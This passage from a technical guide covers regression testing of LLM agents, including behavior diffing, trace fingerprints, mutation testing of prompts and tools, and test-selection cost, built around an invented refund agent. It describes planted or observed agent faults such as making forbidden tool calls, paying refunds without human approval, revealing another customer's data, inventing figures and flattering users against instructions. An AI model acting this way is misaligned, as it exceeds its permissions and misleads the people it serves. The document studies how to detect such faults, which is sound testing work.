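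The number of ratings determines how small a difference the test can confirm. For a threshold with critical value z and N ratings, the smallest significant AUC is roughly:

0.5 + z / √(3N)

With 135 hypotheses and the strictest threshold, 200 ratings can confirm an AUC of about 0.64, and 400 can confirm about 0.60.

To check that the method works, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to answer as 36 different kinds of people, such as a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights, and repeated the test four times for each. In every run, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated topic identified the persona, and on average 65% of the unrelated topics produced such a hypothesis. This test resembles change A because only the prompt changed, but adopting a persona affects far more responses than a sentence about resolving requests on first contact.

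They also tested three real changes to Llama models. The first was extra training on another model's reasoning, the second changed ten facts by editing the weights directly, and the third was meant to make the model forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs:

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
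|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing facts in the model had the strangest side effects. One edit changed the model's answer about where a man had lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often brought up Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics, and it described entertainers as political figures. A conventional yes-or-no test of personality and values had shown almost no change.

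The zero for forgetting Harry Potter is encouraging because it means the method doesn't report false differences in every comparison. But the two models really were different, so this isn't a clean test of false alarms. The refund team could run a cleaner test by comparing two sets of runs from the baseline, since any hypothesis that survives would be a false alarm.

A validated hypothesis can also be partly wrong, because it only has to help the judge tell the versions apart. Hypotheses often combine several differences. One contrasted narrative asides, contradictory claims and problematic statements with step-by-step reasoning and an emphasis on ethics, and any one of these could have been what helped the judge. If the refund team got the hypothesis "apologizes at length, offers fewer alternatives and sounds less certain", it should test each part separately before acting on it.

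The choice of judge also affects the results. For the edited facts, the main judge validated an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts, while two other models validated 14 and 17. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has changed. Generating and testing a hypothesis cost about nine cents, excluding the cost of the responses, so the team could repeat the process with a second judge and start with the hypotheses that pass both times.

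### Comparing word probabilities

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models on the same existing text instead of collecting their responses. It records the probability that each model assigns to every word and combines the two probabilities with 768 numbers that represent the word in its context. Tjuatja and Neubig then train a sparse autoencoder on about 80 million words to find groups of similar words in similar contexts. They keep a group if one model's probabilities are typically higher by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. A language model labels each group, and they correct or discard bad labels by hand.

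They compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of two sizes, with and without training for conversation. The 7-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models were almost equally good at predicting the text overall, but comparing model families produced more distinct groups than comparing sizes or training. For example, OLMo was better at predicting commas and semicolons in certain contexts, and Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks. The conversational version of Llama was much worse overall than the original, but better in 17 of the 26 groups. As with slices, these results show that overall scores can miss differences between groups, but here nobody had to define the groups beforehand.

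A model that predicts a word better won't necessarily use it more, so Tjuatja and Neubig also had the two 13-billion-parameter models write freely. They tested eight predictions on 500 texts from each model, and six were correct. For instance, Llama produced more tabs and OLMo more commas, as predicted.

The refund team can't use this method for change B, because it needs the probability of every word in a text that the team supplies, and closed models rarely provide those probabilities. The method would probably also find the wrong kind of difference. Kempf and colleagues tried a related approach on the Gemini pair, using the points in a response where the two versions' token probabilities disagreed most, and found mostly differences in formatting and minor wording.

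### Behavioral fingerprints

A behavioral fingerprint summarizes a trace as a list of numbers, which makes it possible to compare how two versions act without having a model read every run. Bhardwaj uses 14 numbers covering:

- how often the agent called each tool;
- the number of steps, how deeply tool calls were nested, and how many branches the reasoning had;
- the length and complexity of the final output;
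- the mix of reasoning, tool calls and replies;
- whether an error occurred, and how often the agent recovered;
- the total cost and the cost per step.

Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. It extends the ordinary t-test to several measurements at once:

T² = [n_b·n_c / (n_b + n_c)] · (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c)

Here n_b and n_c are the numbers of baseline and candidate runs, and f̄_b and f̄_c are their average fingerprints. S is a table of how much each feature varies within a version and how strongly the features vary together. Dividing by S gives more weight to shifts in usually stable features and avoids counting one change twice when two features, such as length and cost, rise together.

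Suppose the average reply grows from 35 to 60 words after change B, with a standard deviation of 25 words in both versions and 20 runs of each. If length is the only feature, T² is 10 × 1² = 10. The threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate is about 4.1, so the test detects the change. If the fingerprint also includes four unrelated features that show no difference, T² is still 10 but the threshold rises to about 14, and the test misses it. Adding features therefore helps only if they are likely to change.

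Bhardwaj replaces the features with the few combinations that account for at least 95% of their variation. This can remove a feature that rarely varies, such as whether an error occurred, even though a small change in it might matter most.

Fingerprints also leave out much of what the refund policy covers. Like a comparison of tool names, they miss a refund of the wrong amount or an identity check that comes too late.

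The test also ignores the direction of a change, so it flags an agent that becomes cheaper and makes fewer errors as readily as one that gets worse. Even the direction doesn't always show whether an agent improved. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compared 126 combinations of models and surrounding code on programming tasks, using medians over hundreds of runs as fingerprints. With the same surrounding code, weak models stopped early while strong ones explored for more than 40 turns, so a longer trace may come from a better model.

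### AgentAssay's 86% detection rate

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints achieved 86% detection power, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing. The experiment covered ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions of each method per combination. The fingerprint test used about 20 runs per check.

The 0% is less damning than it sounds. Since every run passed, a test of pass rates was right to report no drop.

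The 86% is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't describe any deliberate change to the agents between the two sets of runs. If both sets came from the same version, 86% would be a false-alarm rate, far above the intended 5%. If the sets did differ in some way, the result shows only that fingerprints are sensitive to that difference, since the tests with injected regressions had not yet been run.

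The figures are also inconsistent. The results table gives 0.86 for fingerprints, with or without a method for adjusting the number of runs, and 0.94 for the full system. The accompanying text gives 0.79, 0.80 and 0.98. The missing description of what changed is a bigger problem than these gaps. A team that wants to use fingerprints can start by comparing two batches of baseline runs many times. If the test reports a difference in much more than 5% of these comparisons, the differences it reports for the candidate are weak evidence of a real change.

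### Long apologies and a rare refund

Suppose the refund team runs both versions on 1,000 customer requests. The new version apologizes in hundreds of conversations where the old one didn't, so many of the model-generated descriptions of differences include the apologies. These descriptions form a large cluster, and the resulting hypothesis easily passes when tested on new requests.

Suppose the candidate has a second new fault. It pays 4% of requests above $200 without involving a human, which the baseline never does. Requests above $200 make up 5% of the sample, or 50 of the 1,000, so the team sees about two unauthorized refunds. Two descriptions are too few to form a cluster. Even if someone tested the right hypothesis, two cases against none would give a one-sided p-value of about 25%. It would take five against none to get below 5%. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that uses AI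 agents to investigate large collections of traces, instructs them not to generalize from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison. This is a sensible precaution against false patterns, but it would also exclude this fault.

The property check for the $200 rule catches both refunds immediately, because it examines each run separately. The more difficult case is a rare fault that no rule covers. One option is to compare the decisions directly. *RADE* (2026) measures the drift between successive versions as:

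D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as refunding, refusing or escalating. D is the share of requests on which the two versions choose differently. *RADE* treats those requests as cases to inspect, because the change may be an improvement. Some outcomes would differ even between two sets of baseline runs, so the team needs to compare D with the share that differs between those sets. The team can usually read every run in which one version paid and the other didn't, and this doesn't require a cluster.

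This comparison misses changes that leave the type of outcome the same. If the candidate refunds two customers correctly but also tells them they can keep coats they were supposed to return, the outcome is still a refund. The model that describes differences may well have described this, but the clustering step would discard both descriptions. The team should search the unclustered descriptions for anything about money, promises or personal data, and have a person read those runs.

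### How the inputs limit what diffing can find

The same fault would be easy to find with different inputs. If all 1,000 requests were for more than $200, the candidate would pay about 40 of them without authorization, probably enough to form a cluster. Kempf and colleagues' missed assumption about gender and the Harry Potter results show the same limit in real models. Pope and colleagues would have found no side effects from the forgetting if they had used only the statements about personality and values.

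The team should compare the two versions on two samples of requests. A random sample of real requests shows how often customers will encounter a difference. A second sample should contain many more of the rare and expensive cases, including large refunds, failed identity checks and requests near the 30-day limit. The team can build this second sample with the generator it uses for property checks, but should add some unusual requests from real customers, because the generator only varies what somebody thought to vary.

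The inputs should also be whole conversations. Kempf and colleagues compared single responses, as did Pope and colleagues, who suggest multi-turn tests as future work. A candidate that gives in when a customer objects to a refusal would look normal in its first reply. Full traces are long, so it helps to align the two runs first and show the describing model mainly the parts where they differ.

### Deciding whether a difference is bad

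None of these methods can show whether a change is a regression. In Pope and colleagues' study, reasoning training made the model more honest and more likely to reject harm, and the pipeline validated these improvements the same way it validated the damage from the edited facts.

Having a language model rank the differences by importance is risky. Kempf and colleagues asked three models to rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The hypothesis "Provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" averaged 2.67, while one about connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions averaged 4.33. A team that read only the hypotheses rated 3 or higher would have missed the plainest description of the problem.

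Someone responsible for the policy should decide, with a few pairs of conversations as evidence. For example, under the policy, the agent should be "courteous and brief", and the long apologies arguably make it more courteous but less brief. A support manager might accept them for damaged items and reject them for routine questions.

Once the manager has decided, the team can turn the decision into a test, such as a limit of one sentence of apology in routine conversations. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an early tool for moving prompts between models, included this step. It shows the outputs of two models side by side and has a language model describe the differences that matter for a stated goal. If a reviewer approves a description, the tool turns it into a new automated measure.

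In a study, 12 participants found 165 errors with RETAIN and 86 with a spreadsheet in the same amount of time. RETAIN's feature for marking which outputs contain a given error was less reliable. On synthetic data, 69% of the outputs it marked contained the error, but it marked only 38% of the outputs that had the error. The feature used GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better. Still, the refund team should check any new apology test against conversations that people have labeled before relying on its counts.

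## Measuring what a test suite catches by planting faults

Even a refund team that uses all of these methods doesn't know how many faults they would catch. If its suite has passed ten releases in a row, the agent may have stayed good, or the tests may be too weak to detect its faults. Mutation testing helps distinguish these cases. The team makes a copy of the agent with one deliberate fault, called a mutant, and runs the suite on it. If the tests detect the fault, they "kill" the mutant. If the mutant survives, the suite probably lacks a test for that kind of fault. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes the share of mutants killed, known as the mutation score, as a standard measure of how effective a suite is.

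### Planting a fault in a prompt

In ordinary code, a program makes mutants with small edits such as changing `>` to `>=`. For a prose policy, the team edits an instruction instead:

1. Choose one instruction and delete or weaken it. "Send refunds above $200 to a human" could disappear, become "Consider sending refunds above $200 to a human", or name $2,000 instead.
2. Run a separate probe on the baseline and the mutant to confirm that the behavior changed. Here, several verified customers could each ask for $260.
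3. Run the suite on the mutant, without adding the probe to it.
4. Run the suite just as often on an unchanged copy of the baseline.
5. Divide the number of mutants detected by the number whose behavior changed.

Without the probe, a surviving mutant could mean either that the suite is weak or that the edit did nothing.

Bhardwaj lists twelve mutation operators, or standard ways of making a mutant, which also cover the rest of the agent:

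| Part | Operators |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, remove an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, add misleading text to a description |
| Model | Swap in a comparable model, or an older or weaker version |
| Context | Cut it short, add irrelevant documents, reorder it |

Some of these edits shouldn't make any test fail. A good agent behaves the same when "Send" becomes "Forward", so a failure there shows that the agent is fragile, not that the suite is strong. Bhardwaj acknowledges this difference, but the overall score counts failures from harmless edits the same as failures from edits that should matter. It is clearer to treat harmless edits as metamorphic relations and calculate the mutation score only from the others.

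Rehan chooses the fault before making the edit. Each specification lists errors, such as skipping the identity check or revealing personal data on request. A coding agent then rewrites the prompt to cause one of them, keeping it close to what a careless developer might write. This method suits prompts that a program generates afresh each time, because they have no fixed sentence to delete.

Even five mutants take 3,750 runs if each is run ten times on each of the 75 combinations from the refund generator. Bhardwaj estimates that using 30% of the operators and stopping each test early would cut the number of runs by 85%, assuming early stopping halves the runs per test. The team doesn't need to plant faults again for every release, since doing so measures the suite rather than the candidate.

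### Edits that change nothing

A mutant is equivalent if it behaves exactly like the original. For an agent, this means that every input gives the same distribution of outputs. No test can detect an equivalent mutant, so the score should exclude it. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, even for ordinary code.

Deleting an instruction may often produce an equivalent or nearly equivalent mutant, because models ignore some instructions and removing an ignored one would probably change little. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared 17,930 conversation turns from a career-counseling study with the system prompt of the study's GPT-4o agent. The agent followed easily checked rules, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised participants in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged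 them, although the prompt told it to challenge them gently. The paper didn't test deletions.

Other instructions are redundant because the model would behave the same way without them. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) removed rules that told eight models to disregard personal stories when making decisions, and this shifted the outcomes by only 0.9%. The refund agent may likewise stay polite if the team deletes "courteous". The word is still worth keeping, because the new model in change B may be less polite without it.

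If the probe shows no change, the team should check which of these explanations applies. A redundant rule is harmless, but an ignored rule means the baseline already breaks the policy.

A probe that finds no difference also doesn't prove that a mutant is equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes "stubborn" mutants, which behave differently only on inputs that are hard to find. Suppose a weakened $200 rule makes the agent pay 4% of large refunds without involving a human. Five runs of the probe would show no difference 82% of the time.

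As a practical rule, Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated runs on several scenarios show no significant difference from the original agent. The team should choose these scenarios from outside the suite. If it used the suite itself, it would classify every surviving mutant as equivalent, and the score would always be 100%.

### Random variation that looks like a detection

Rehan counts a mutant as detected if at least one test fails. An unchanged agent can also fail a test, so some apparent detections have nothing to do with the planted fault. If an unchanged agent passes each of 47 independent tests 99% of the time, it will still fail at least one of them in 38% of runs of the full suite.

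If this suite truly detected 60% of mutants, the measured score would be about 75%, because random failures would add 38% of the remaining mutants. This is why the team needs to run the suite on unchanged copies too. With s as the measured score and f as the share of unchanged copies that the suite flags, an approximate correction is:

corrected score = (s − f) / (1 − f)

Here this gives (0.75 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 60%.

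Bhardwaj's definition accounts for variation but has a similar weakness. It counts a mutant as detected under any of three conditions: the verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly by at least a set amount, or the distribution of outputs or traces shifts significantly. The first condition is too loose because "pass" and "inconclusive" are different verdicts. Suppose an agent passes 95% of the time and must show that its rate is at least 85%. With 50 runs, the verdict is "pass" about 54% of the time and "inconclusive" nearly all the rest, so two sets of runs from the same agent would get different verdicts about half the time. Requiring a significant drop in the pass rate, corrected for the number of tests, avoids this.

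A mutant that writes longer replies would satisfy the condition about distributions even if every test in the suite still passed. Such a shift helps confirm that an edit had an effect, but it counts as a detection only if the team would investigate the same shift in a real candidate.

### Faults planted in ten workflows

The largest of these studies, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), uses ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit that lets agents hand conversations to one another. In one workflow, a triage agent sends customers either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seat bookings. Each agent may use some tools but not others.

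Together the workflows had 49 agents, 47 tools, 41 possible handoffs and 248 restrictions on which agent could use which tool. Each of the fourteen operators changed one element at a time, for example by removing a handoff, making a tool return errors, lifting a restriction or clearing an agent's instructions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh limited the number of mutants per operator and tested 1,084 of the 1,873 possible mutants, using 29,601 agent runs.

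They ran each test three times and used three criteria for detecting a mutant:

- **Structure:** the tools used, the blocked calls or the handoffs differ from the original's.
- **Outcome:** the agent now refuses or fails where it used to succeed, or the reverse, or its steps come in a different order.
- **Safety:** the mutant successfully makes a tool call that the original forbids.

They compared four suites, each made by a simple rule. The numbers of detectable mutants are in brackets:

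| Suite | Test prompts | Structure (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agents within two handoffs of the start, and their tools | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task success | One to reach each agent and one to use a tool it has | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | A 10% sample of the full suite | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full | Every agent, allowed tool, handoff and restriction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

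The developer suite was the best of the three ordinary suites, but it missed 78 of the 177 mutants that made forbidden calls. Suppose a mutant lets the agent for common questions change seat bookings. A customer who asks about luggage gets the same answer as before, so a test reveals the fault only if it asks that agent to change a seat. The full suite makes this kind of forbidden request for every restriction, which accounts for 248 of its 403 prompts. For the refund agent, the equivalent is a customer who asks for $260 and pushes for immediate payment.

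The full suite caught 100% of detectable mutants by construction, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as detectable only if at least one related prompt from that suite revealed it. The figure is a reference point for the other suites rather than evidence that this way of testing catches every fault.

The results for cleared instructions are closest to change A. Under the outcome criterion, the ordinary suites detected between 27% and 38% of these mutants:

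| Suite | Detected, of 37 detectable mutants | Share of 37 | Share of all 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 14 | 38% | 30% |
| Task success | 12 | 32% | 26% |
| Random | 10 | 27% | 21% |
| Full | 37 | 100% | 79% |

The last column includes the ten mutants that no related prompt revealed. Some of those may have been equivalent, so the true detection rates probably lie between the two columns. The operator also cleared an agent's entire prompt hint. Deleting or softening one sentence would usually be a smaller change and might be harder to detect.

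The structure and outcome criteria count any difference from the original, including harmless ones. They show whether a prompt exposed a change, but a real suite also needs an oracle that marks the change as a failure. If the team's tests check only the final answer, they will probably detect fewer of these mutants.

Random variation could instead raise the scores. A test detected a mutant if at least two of its three runs differed from the original's usual behavior. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual behavior in 20% of runs, one test gives a false detection about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten tests does so 67% of the time. The paper gives no figure for how often false detections occurred, despite a promise to report it.

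Every run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that also wrote the test prompts. Another model might attempt forbidden calls more or less often, which would change the safety scores in particular. The ordinary suites imitate common testing habits but were not written by developers, and they are much smaller than the full suite.

### Two accounts of removing a restriction

Kahani and Bagherzadeh report that ordinary suites detected the removal of a restriction less often than any other fault, at 19% to 28% under the outcome criterion. They explain that removing a restriction quietly gives the agent a new ability, which it seldom uses. This explanation conflicts with their own definition of the fault, under which the agent still can't call the tool because it has no permission to use it. A different operator both lifts the restriction and grants permission.

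None of the 126 mutants with a deleted restriction made a forbidden call, which fits the definition. If the tool stayed unavailable, deleting the restriction gave the agents no new ability, and the differences the tests detected may have come from how the system records blocked calls or from random variation. The 19% to 28% range is therefore weak evidence that ordinary suites miss dangerous permissions.

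The safety scores are better evidence because they include only mutants that made a forbidden call. Of those 177 mutants, 116 came from granting permission for a restricted tool and 61 from redirecting an agent to the wrong tool.

### Planted faults in TDAD

Rehan planted six or seven faults in each of the four TDAD agents, then ran the visible tests, which had guided the writing of the prompt, on the faulty agents. For the first versions, the tests detected an average of 100% of the faults in customer support and expense approval, 94% in data analysis and 86% in incident response. For the revised versions, the average was 100% for all four agents. Like Rehan's other results, these averages cover only the runs that compiled.

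Two faults survived. A data-analysis agent that invented numbers escaped detection in one of three runs, and an incident-response agent that skipped looking up the official procedure escaped in both of its successful runs. The second finding is more useful because the gap is consistent and a team could close it with one test. The tests for the revised versions detected both faults. Each agent had so few faults that one survivor lowers a run's score by 14 to 17 points, so scores of 86% and 100% differ by one fault.

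It would be wrong to conclude that Rehan's tests are two or three times as good as the ordinary suites in the other study, because almost everything about the measurements differs:

| | Kahani and Bagherzadeh | Rehan |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | One element of a workflow changed | A prompt rewritten to cause a named error |
| Mutants that count | Those that a full-suite prompt revealed | Those that a probe confirmed |
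| Detection | Behavior differs from the original's | At least one test fails |
| Suite | Prompts chosen by a general rule | About 34 to 53 tests written for that agent |
| Model | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Rehan's faults were also easier to catch. Each one breaks an important rule in the specification that the tests were based on. That specification includes the list of faults, so the agent that wrote the tests may have seen it.

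Excluding inactive mutants can raise the score further. In Rehan's experiments, 87% of the planned faults passed the probe, and the rest were left out of the score. Some of the excluded mutants may have been harmless, but Rehan acknowledges that others may have been real blind spots. Faults that appear only in unusual conversations are the most likely to fail a probe, and the test suite is likely to miss them too. If every excluded fault had been real and undetected, a score of 100% would have dropped to 87%. A team can report the score both ways, with inactive mutants excluded and with them counted as missed.

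### Five faults in the refund agent

The following table applies the methods described so far to five mutants of the refund agent, one for each policy rule. It is reasoning about an invented agent, not experimental data. It assumes that each edit has the intended effect every time:

| Mutant | Property check | Invariance relation | Directional relation | Reference trace | Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
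| Verifies identity after the refund | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Allows refunds for 60 days, not 30 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Never escalates refunds above $200 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Reveals another customer's data | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Is cold instead of courteous | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

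The results depend on the details of each test:

- The property checks are the five from earlier, with canary values in the data and test cases on both sides of each limit.
- The invariance relation rewords a request and compares the actions.
- The directional relations raise a refund from $150 to $250 and move a delivery from 20 days ago to 40, and expect the decision to change.
- The reference traces cover the $45 lamp and the $260 coat, and compare the required order of actions and the final database.
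- The diff compares full traces from 1,000 ordinary requests, of which 50 are for more than $200 and only about 10 fall between day 31 and day 60.

Small changes to the tests would alter several entries. Either an approved trace for a delivery 40 days ago or a diff with more late requests would catch the second mutant. A model judge that rates courtesy might catch the last mutant.

The invariance relation misses all five mutants because each makes the same mistake however the customer phrases the request. It can still catch faults that the property checks miss. Suppose a sixth mutant adds "keep upset customers happy" to the prompt, and the agent starts paying for worn coats, but only when the customer is angry. The policy doesn't mention wear, so no property check applies, but the invariance relation finds the fault by comparing the angry request with the polite one.

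The property checks look strong partly because they come from the same written rules that the five faults break. A mutation score depends on which faults the team thought of planting.

### Do planted faults resemble real regressions?

A high score on planted faults matters only if the suite also catches real ones. Software engineers call this assumption the coupling effect: tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones.

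Good evidence from ordinary code supports measuring a test suite by planting faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google using nearly 400,000 mutants, which are versions of the code with a small planted fault. The study counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if the old tests missed the mutant and the test that came with the bug fix caught it. This was true of 70% of the bugs, which developers might have prevented by writing a test for the mutant. The researchers inspected 50 of the other bugs and attributed the lack of coupling in 27 of them to mutation operators (the rules for generating mutants) that were too weak or missing.

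The evidence is weaker for neural networks. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with 86 real faults in programs that train neural networks. They made some mutants by corrupting the training data or code and retraining, and others by altering a trained network directly. They measured coupling, the extent to which inputs that expose a mutant also expose the real fault, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was about 0.6 for the best retraining operators and about 0.5 for the best direct alterations.

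Ahmed and colleagues also measured how much the two sets of exposing inputs overlapped, as a share of all the inputs in either set. The median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25 for the retraining operators and lower for most direct alterations. A mutant can therefore help find some tests that expose a real fault but miss many others.

The coupling effect may also be different for prompts, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated it at scale for changes to prompts and tools. AgentAssay's experiments included 750 trials for mutation analysis, but the paper gives no mutation score for them. Neither Rehan nor Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested whether suites that caught their planted faults also caught real regressions.

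Bhardwaj nevertheless offers a theorem that connects the two:

P(detecting a real regression) ≥ τ · (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on behavior, and δ₀ is the average effect of one mutation. If the mutation score is 80% and the regression's effect is three times that average, the formula gives at least a 76% chance of detection.

The proof assumes that any real regression is a combination of simple mutations and that the suite's chances of detecting each of them are roughly independent. This assumption can fail because a larger regression is easier to detect only if the suite measures the behavior that changed. The property checks in the table catch four of the five mutants, a score of 80%, but none of them examines tone, so they have no chance of detecting change B even if it makes the agent three times as cold as the last mutant does.

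Change A also doesn't fit the assumption well, because it adds a reasonable sentence that competes with existing rules, whereas most planted faults delete or contradict a rule. A closer imitation would add other well-meant sentences, such as "avoid unnecessary handoffs" or "trust loyal customers". The probe could then show which ones cause unauthorized refunds. Running the suite on an older or weaker model imitates change B more realistically than editing the prompt does, although a newer model may fail in different ways.

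The refund team's history is a better source of realistic mutants. If an earlier prompt caused a known fault, the team can restore the old wording and check whether the current suite catches the fault. The team can also test the coupling effect directly by setting some of these old faults aside, improving the suite using only invented mutants, and then counting how many of the old faults the suite detects.

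## Choosing which tests to run and when to block a release

A suite that catches most planted faults is useful only if the team can afford to run it. A full test costs:

cost = cases × runs per case × price per run

Suppose the refund team has 300 cases and runs each one ten times. In a typical conversation the agent calls the model six times, and each call sends the prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. That comes to about 24,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per run. At the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI list, testing one version would cost:

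| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One run | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.03 | $95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.06 | $189 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.06 | $189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.13 | $378 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.25 | $756 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.32 | $945 |

The simulated customer and any model judge cost extra. The team can use a cheaper model to play the customer, but the agent has to run on the model that real customers will get.

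Prompt caching lowers the cost because the provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input on Opus 5.5, instead of $4. If 20,000 of the 24,000 input tokens come from the cache, a run costs about $0.05 and the full test about $162. The model still writes a new answer each time, so caching doesn't make the ten runs identical.

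Both companies also halve the price of batched requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The discount is more useful for a judge that grades finished traces than for running the agent, where each step of a conversation has to wait for the one before.

Even $162 is too much to spend on every edit. Somebody tuning a prompt might try 20 wordings in a day, which would cost $3,240. If a run takes a minute and the provider allows 50 at once, each full test also takes an hour.

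Other agents cost far more to test. Bhardwaj estimates $25,000 to $75,000 for one check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, assuming complex runs at $5 to $15 each, but Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a coding agent with six different models on 500 programming tasks. Attempting every task once used 335 million to 945 million tokens, or roughly $1,400 to $3,900 at Opus 5.5's prices without caching.

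### Why the edited sentence is a poor guide

For ordinary code, a tool can record which lines each test executes and then rerun only the tests that execute a changed line. This doesn't work for prompts, because the model reads the whole prompt on every call. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects.

Change A shows the danger of choosing tests by topic. "Resolve requests on first contact whenever possible" mentions neither money nor identity, so a team that chose tests this way might check whether conversations got shorter and never run the $260 coat case.

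Real prompt edits can affect behavior that has little to do with their subject. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) took two prompt revisions from the history of mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and ran each version on 500 programming tasks with the same small model. One revision mainly changed the instructions for submitting finished work. It renamed the submission command and told the agent to submit only after completing all reading, editing and testing. After this revision, the share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and results got worse in 28 of 52 slices.

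Muse and colleagues appear to have run each version only once. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same coding agent's best and worst scores over ten runs can differ by up to six points, so chance could explain some of the 5.8-point fall. Muse and colleagues also counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure than before.

The other revision replaced commands written as text with proper tool calls, and the share of tasks solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. That rise is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but 12 of 60 slices still got worse.

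*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) offers weaker evidence, which comes from single answers rather than agents. Adding "meta-instructions", which guide how the model approaches its answer, was associated with math scores about 0.10 lower. Much of that difference came from one dataset, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

### Running a few cases from every slice

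CASPER, the method that Muse and colleagues built, doesn't try to guess the damage from the text of an edit. It runs a few cases from every slice on the changed agent and uses the results to decide where to look next:

1. Run the full suite on the baseline and save the logs.
2. Calculate ten numbers from each log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent returned to the same file.
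3. Search for slices whose cases have similar numbers and nearly all passed or nearly all failed. The slices in the study had 5 to 19 cases.
4. Run one to four cases from each slice on the candidate.
5. Calculate the rise in the failure rate among those cases. A classifier, trained on earlier changes, uses this rise and the share of the slice tested to label the slice as regressed, improved or unchanged.
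6. Put the regressed slices first, and within each label rank the slices by how much the agent's behavior changed.

With one case per slice, step 4 takes 52 runs instead of 500. With four it takes 208, so the saving shrinks quickly.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on the two prompt revisions and two changes of model. They plotted the share of regressed slices found against the share of slices checked, and compared the area under that curve with the area for a random order. CASPER's area was larger in every test, by 8% to 49%. The largest gain was on the submission edit with three cases per slice, where CASPER's area was 0.60 and the random order's was 0.40.

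The size of that advantage is uncertain. A random order should average about 0.5 if the curve covers the whole list, but the reported averages for random orders are 0.40 to 0.45. Muse and colleagues also chose CASPER's settings for each change after seeing which did best on it. CASPER uses the new runs, which a random order doesn't use, so simply sorting the slices by their rise in failures would have been a tougher comparison.

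The classifier found between 66% and 88% of the regressed slices when tested on a change it hadn't seen. It did worst on the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, where only 7 of the 52 slices had regressed. CASPER can also miss a narrow fault inside a slice. If one case in a slice of ten has broken, a random sample of four will miss it 60% of the time.

### Choosing cases that represent the suite

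Ayyad and colleagues wanted a small set of cases whose pass rate would match that of the full suite. They chose it from earlier runs:

1. Take the traces from one or more recent full runs, preferably at least three.
2. Group the cases by how many of those runs they passed.
3. Delete words that reveal the result, such as "passed", and names that identify the software project.
4. Convert the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, and combine the steps into one list of numbers per trace.
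5. Within each group, average the lists and select the cases closest to that average. Give each group its fair share of the subset.
6. Run only those cases on later versions.

They measured the error in percentage points as the gap between the subset's pass rate and the full suite's, using the root mean square over later runs:

error = √(average of (subset rate − full rate)²)

The next table shows the errors when the subset was 10% of the suite and the agent's model or settings changed:

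| How they chose the cases | Median error | Largest error, typical draw | Largest error, unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
| At random within the pass-count groups | 5.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| Closest to the group's average | 4.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

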